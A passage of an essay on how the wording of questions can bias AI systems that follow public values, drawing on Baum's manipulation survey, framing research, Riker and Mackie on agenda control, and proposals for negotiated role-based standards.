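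The person who chooses the wording has this power even without meaning to use it. A careless choice makes the AI's values depend on arbitrary wording, while someone who chooses with a result in mind replaces the public's decision with their own. Cariani and colleagues gave the risk of manipulation as one reason for wanting translation invariance.

### Ways to manipulate aggregate values

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum 2024, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute) surveys ways to bias an AI that follows society's values. It defines manipulation broadly, as any action that changes society's aggregate values and so leads to a result the person acting prefers. Some manipulations change the system's design, such as its rules about whose values count, while others leave the design alone and change the people whose values the system measures. The table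 lists some of Baum's examples and applies the strict definition of a frame to each.

| Manipulation | What it changes | Is it framing? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only allies' values | Whose values count | No |
| Killing rivals, or stopping them from voting | Whose values count | No |
| Forcing rivals to assimilate | What people value | No |
| Asking loaded questions | How people answer | Only if the texts are equivalent |
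| Restricting the options | What people can answer | Only if the substantive choice stays the same |
| Gerrymandering (drawing voting districts to favour one side) | How the system combines answers | No |

Many loaded phrases change the question as well as its wording, because they add a claim or a judgement. Two accurate texts about correct and wrong answers add neither, so the bias is harder to spot. Baum does not discuss the choice of basic propositions.

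Framing is easier to hide than most of these methods. In Baum's most extreme case, one country builds a very powerful AI that follows the values of everyone alive, and a rival country kills the first country's people so that the AI will follow the rival's values. The killings would be obvious, but if a developer tries two accurate texts and keeps the one with the more convenient result, outsiders see only an accurate question. Baum warns that when several designs are ethically defensible, designers can work out which one favours the outcome they want and choose it for that reason. Developers could make this harder by publishing every text they tried, with its results.

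Baum's definition also covers teaching ethics and arguing in public, which he thinks are usually good. He suggests that a manipulation may be good if an existing social choice process supports it, if it improves how the system decides whose values count or how it measures and combines them, or if it is good under an independent ethical theory. These tests can conflict. If a system counts only living adults, killing some of them is neutral by the second test, although it is illegal and wrong under most ethical theories.

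A text that states the numbers of both correct and wrong answers plausibly passes the second test, because it leaves voters less to work out. But Baum argues that designers cannot use society's aggregate values to tell good manipulation from bad, just as they cannot use them to decide whose values count.

Designers could avoid some of these problems by using an ethical framework that does not depend on what people value, or by combining such a framework with social choice. For example, an AI could mainly maximise welfare and follow the public's values where doing so reduces welfare only slightly. Baum accepts that designers can bias these frameworks too. A developer who writes an AI's rules alone has at least as much power as one who words a survey. The worry about power is therefore a reason to limit developers' discretion over wording, but not enough by itself to justify giving up aggregation.

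### What readers learn from a choice of words

Some framing effects may be reasonable because readers learn different things from each wording. People rate ground beef labeled "75% lean" more highly than ground beef labeled "25% fat". The traditional explanation is that "lean" has more pleasant associations. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the possibility that people who read "75% lean" infer that beef is typically less lean, while people who read "25% fat" infer that it is typically less fatty.

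Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two texts are information equivalent if readers can infer nothing relevant to their decision from the speaker's choice between them. Sher and McKenzie argue that framing effects have their usual implications for rationality only if the texts are information equivalent.

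McKenzie and his collaborators tested both speakers and listeners. In one experiment, speakers were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had started full. In another, people read about either the shots a basketball player had made or the shots the player had missed, and then estimated how well other players shot. Those who read about shots made gave lower estimates. The researchers gave these estimates to new participants, along with a neutral description of the player. The new participants rated the player more highly when they received an estimate from someone who had read about shots made. The inference about other players was therefore enough to reproduce the framing effect, even with a neutral description.

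The same reasoning could affect the vote on the health assistant. Suppose a reader thinks the assistant is equally likely to be better or worse than similar tools, and believes that developers describe better tools by their correct answers 80 per cent of the time but worse tools only 40 per cent of the time.

- After reading that 90 users in 100 will get a correct answer, the reader should put the chance that the assistant is better than similar tools at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67 per cent.
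- After reading that 10 users in 100 will get a wrong answer, the reader should put it at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25 per cent.

Both readers reason correctly from their beliefs and could reasonably vote differently. But the developer assigned the texts at random in this vote, so the text a reader saw gave no information about how the assistant compared with other tools. A reader who knew this should have stayed at 50 per cent. The effect might show that the voters were rational, but it would still make the result a poor guide to what an accurately informed public wants. The developer could address this by stating the error rates of similar tools and of pharmacists in both texts.

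Readers may also stop drawing these inferences if they distrust the speaker. Leong (2018) found that when speakers and listeners competed, speakers no longer chose frames according to what was typical, and listeners no longer drew different conclusions from different frames. People who suspect that a developer wants a particular result might likewise discount the developer's wording.

Much of this evidence concerns descriptions of a single feature, such as fat content. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) discuss the same account for chances, such as a 90 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of losing. Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* leaves open whether the account applies to choices between a certain and a risky option, as in the disease problem. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, argues more generally that researchers assume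 their texts are equivalent and are sometimes wrong.

If two texts convey different information, a difference in how people vote on them is not necessarily framing dependence in the strict sense, and the premise gives no reason to object to it. The developer still has to judge which differences between the texts are informative and whether what readers infer from them is true.

### Seeing one act under two descriptions

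The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further, arguing that someone can rationally value an outcome differently under two descriptions while knowing that both describe the same thing. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander whose fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his fleet, but prefers failing his fleet to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

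Bermúdez argues that people prefer things for reasons, and that a single description of a complex situation brings out only some of the reasons that matter. Someone who tries to take all of them into account may have to consider the situation under several descriptions, and may value it differently under each. He contrasts this with typical framing experiments, in which people often fail to notice that two options are the same and change their answers once someone points it out.

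Mandel finds Bermúdez's argument unconvincing. *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons* (Żuradzki, 2022) suggests that it may apply more widely than Bermúdez claims, because moral reasons could explain changes of judgment even in many of the classic experiments. One could also reply that each of Agamemnon's preferences holds only if other things are equal. He would rather follow the goddess than fail the fleet if nothing else were at stake, but his daughter's life is at stake too. On this reading, he has conflicting considerations and has not yet formed an overall preference.

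Similar conflicts could arise in a vote about an AI system. Suppose an assistant for teenagers could tell parents when their child writes about skipping school. A voter might prefer "keeping parents informed" to staying silent, but prefer staying silent to "breaking a teenager's confidence". If the ballot used only one of these descriptions, its author would in effect choose the voter's answer.

If Bermúdez is right, the voter has made no mistake that a clearer question could correct. But the developer still has to decide whether the assistant should tell parents, and the voter's two preferences support opposite decisions. A voter who has weighed both descriptions and reached an overall view can give that view instead. A ballot should therefore include both descriptions and let voters say they are undecided.

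It also matters who chooses the description. Bermúdez suggests that people can resist temptation by reframing a long-term goal, for instance as a successful struggle against the temptation. A person who does this chooses the frame for their own purposes, whereas in a survey the developer chooses it for everyone. Even if responding to frames is rational, that does not give a developer the authority to choose other people's frames.

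### Choosing the frame fairly

People often accept a decision because the procedure was fair, even if another fair procedure would have led to a different result. Before Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, the UK's Electoral Commission tested the Scottish government's proposed question. It advised removing the opening words, "Do you agree", because they could encourage people to vote yes, and the government accepted the change. Nobody had to show that every wording would produce the same result. An AI developer could similarly ask an independent body to test its questions, or ask representatives of opposing sides to agree on the text.

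In 1982 the political scientist William Riker argued that even when a voting procedure looks fair, agenda control and tactical voting deprive majority decisions of meaning as statements of what the people want. In a Condorcet cycle, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A chair who wants C can hold a vote between A and B, which A wins, and then one between A and C, which C wins. A chair who wants B can start with A against C instead, and B then beats C. Outsiders who see only the final vote cannot tell whether the winner would have lost under another agenda. Riker concluded that elections are valuable because they let voters remove officials, not because they reveal a popular will.

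One of Riker's examples was the US House of Representatives' 1956 vote on federal aid for schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a congressman from New York, proposed an amendment denying aid to segregated schools. The House adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill. Riker believed the original bill would have passed, which would complete a cycle: a majority preferred the original bill to no bill, no bill to the amended bill, and the amended bill to the original.

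In a 2003 book, the political scientist Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's historical cases and argued that the evidence for cycles in them was weak. In the schools case, Riker had to infer how the House would have voted on the original bill. Mackie argued that this bill would probably have failed too. If so, a majority preferred no bill to either version, and there was no cycle for anyone to exploit. He also argued that cycles are rare in practice, and that reasonable voting rules usually give the same result when applied to people's actual preferences.

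Mackie's reply rebuts the inference that results are meaningless because agenda control could change them. It is less reassuring about wording, which can reverse a vote between two options without any cycle. Legislators also hear opponents describe a bill in competing ways before they vote, whereas survey respondents may see only one text. Mackie's approach still applies to wording, because developers can test how often rewording reverses a decision instead of assuming that it always or never does. A reversed result is still informative, since opposite majorities under two equivalent texts suggest that the public is divided.

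When the public is divided and there is no good reason to favour either text, a developer could draw lots between them. This would prevent the developer from choosing the result, although someone would still have to choose the texts for the draw. A lottery can settle the decision fairly, but it doesn't show what people value.

For some purposes, a developer needs only a fair decision. If the public votes on whether one assistant should answer questions about doses, it may accept the winning policy and vote again later. But if the developer uses the result as training data, the model might learn a general attitude to medical risk and apply it to cases that nobody voted on. A fair lottery between texts would justify the decision about doses, but not the general attitude.

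### Standards for an AI's role

A developer could also stop trying to specify what the public values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. Everyone with a relevant stake would negotiate and agree on the standards. There would be many systems with different standards, rather than one powerful system that follows the combined preferences of humanity.

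The proposal rests partly on doubts that preferences represent values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a record of the preferences leaves out what led to them. Two people may both prefer a frank reply, one because it is honest and the other because it is short, but disagree about a long, honest one. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) draws on a philosophical distinction between "thin" concepts, such as good and bad, and "thick" ones, such as honest and cruel, which also describe what is good or bad about something. A preference recorded without its reasons is closer to a thin concept.

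A second doubt is that the common practice of representing preferences by a single number for each option assumes people can compare any two options. Someone who values both honesty and kindness may have no fixed rate at which to trade one for the other. Preferences also change over time and with context. Finally, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that developers confuse judgments about a particular norm with overall preferences. An annotator who marks a response as less harmful does not necessarily think it is better overall.

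Modelling people's biases may not solve the problem, because when someone's choice changes with the wording, their choices are compatible with a preference for either option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that favouring simpler explanations does not remove this kind of ambiguity, or even rule out that people consistently choose what they least want.

An agreed role can sometimes justify using one frame. If people agree that a health assistant should meet the standards of a pharmacy, and those standards require staff to explain both benefits and risks, the developer has a reason to include both in the question. Specifying values by role can also preserve distinctions that pooling everyone's preferences could hide. In Li's example, nurses may focus on patient advocacy and holistic care, while physicians may focus on accurate diagnosis and treatment, although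 both professions accept principles such as respect for autonomy.

Framing can still affect the choice of role. Negotiators may expect the assistant for teenagers to tell parents about missed lessons if they describe it as a tutor, but to keep a teenager's secrets if they describe it as a companion. This is framing only in a broad sense, because the two roles are not equivalent, but either could accurately describe the same product before anyone has agreed on its standards.

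Drafting creates a similar problem. Suppose negotiators consider ten kinds of medical question and agree that the assistant should answer six of them. One draft lists the four forbidden kinds and allows all others, while another lists the six allowed kinds and forbids all others. Both drafts give the same result for all ten kinds, so the negotiators may see no reason to argue about which to adopt. But when users start asking an eleventh kind of question, the first draft requires an answer and the second requires a refusal.

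Negotiation has an advantage over a survey because the parties can see the draft, propose another and explain why the difference matters. If everyone must agree, a party can also refuse a text that works against it, whereas a majority vote could impose that text on a minority. This protection depends on what happens if the talks fail, because a developer that can release its system without an agreement has less reason to compromise than the people the system will affect.

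Li supports moving towards negotiated standards for particular settings, but warns that communities have to work to form and communicate their values, and that the quality of the result may depend on the social infrastructure available to help them. Groups with more resources could therefore gain more influence, which could worsen existing inequalities. For example, a company with lawyers may write the first draft of a standard, while a patients' group has only a few volunteers to read it.
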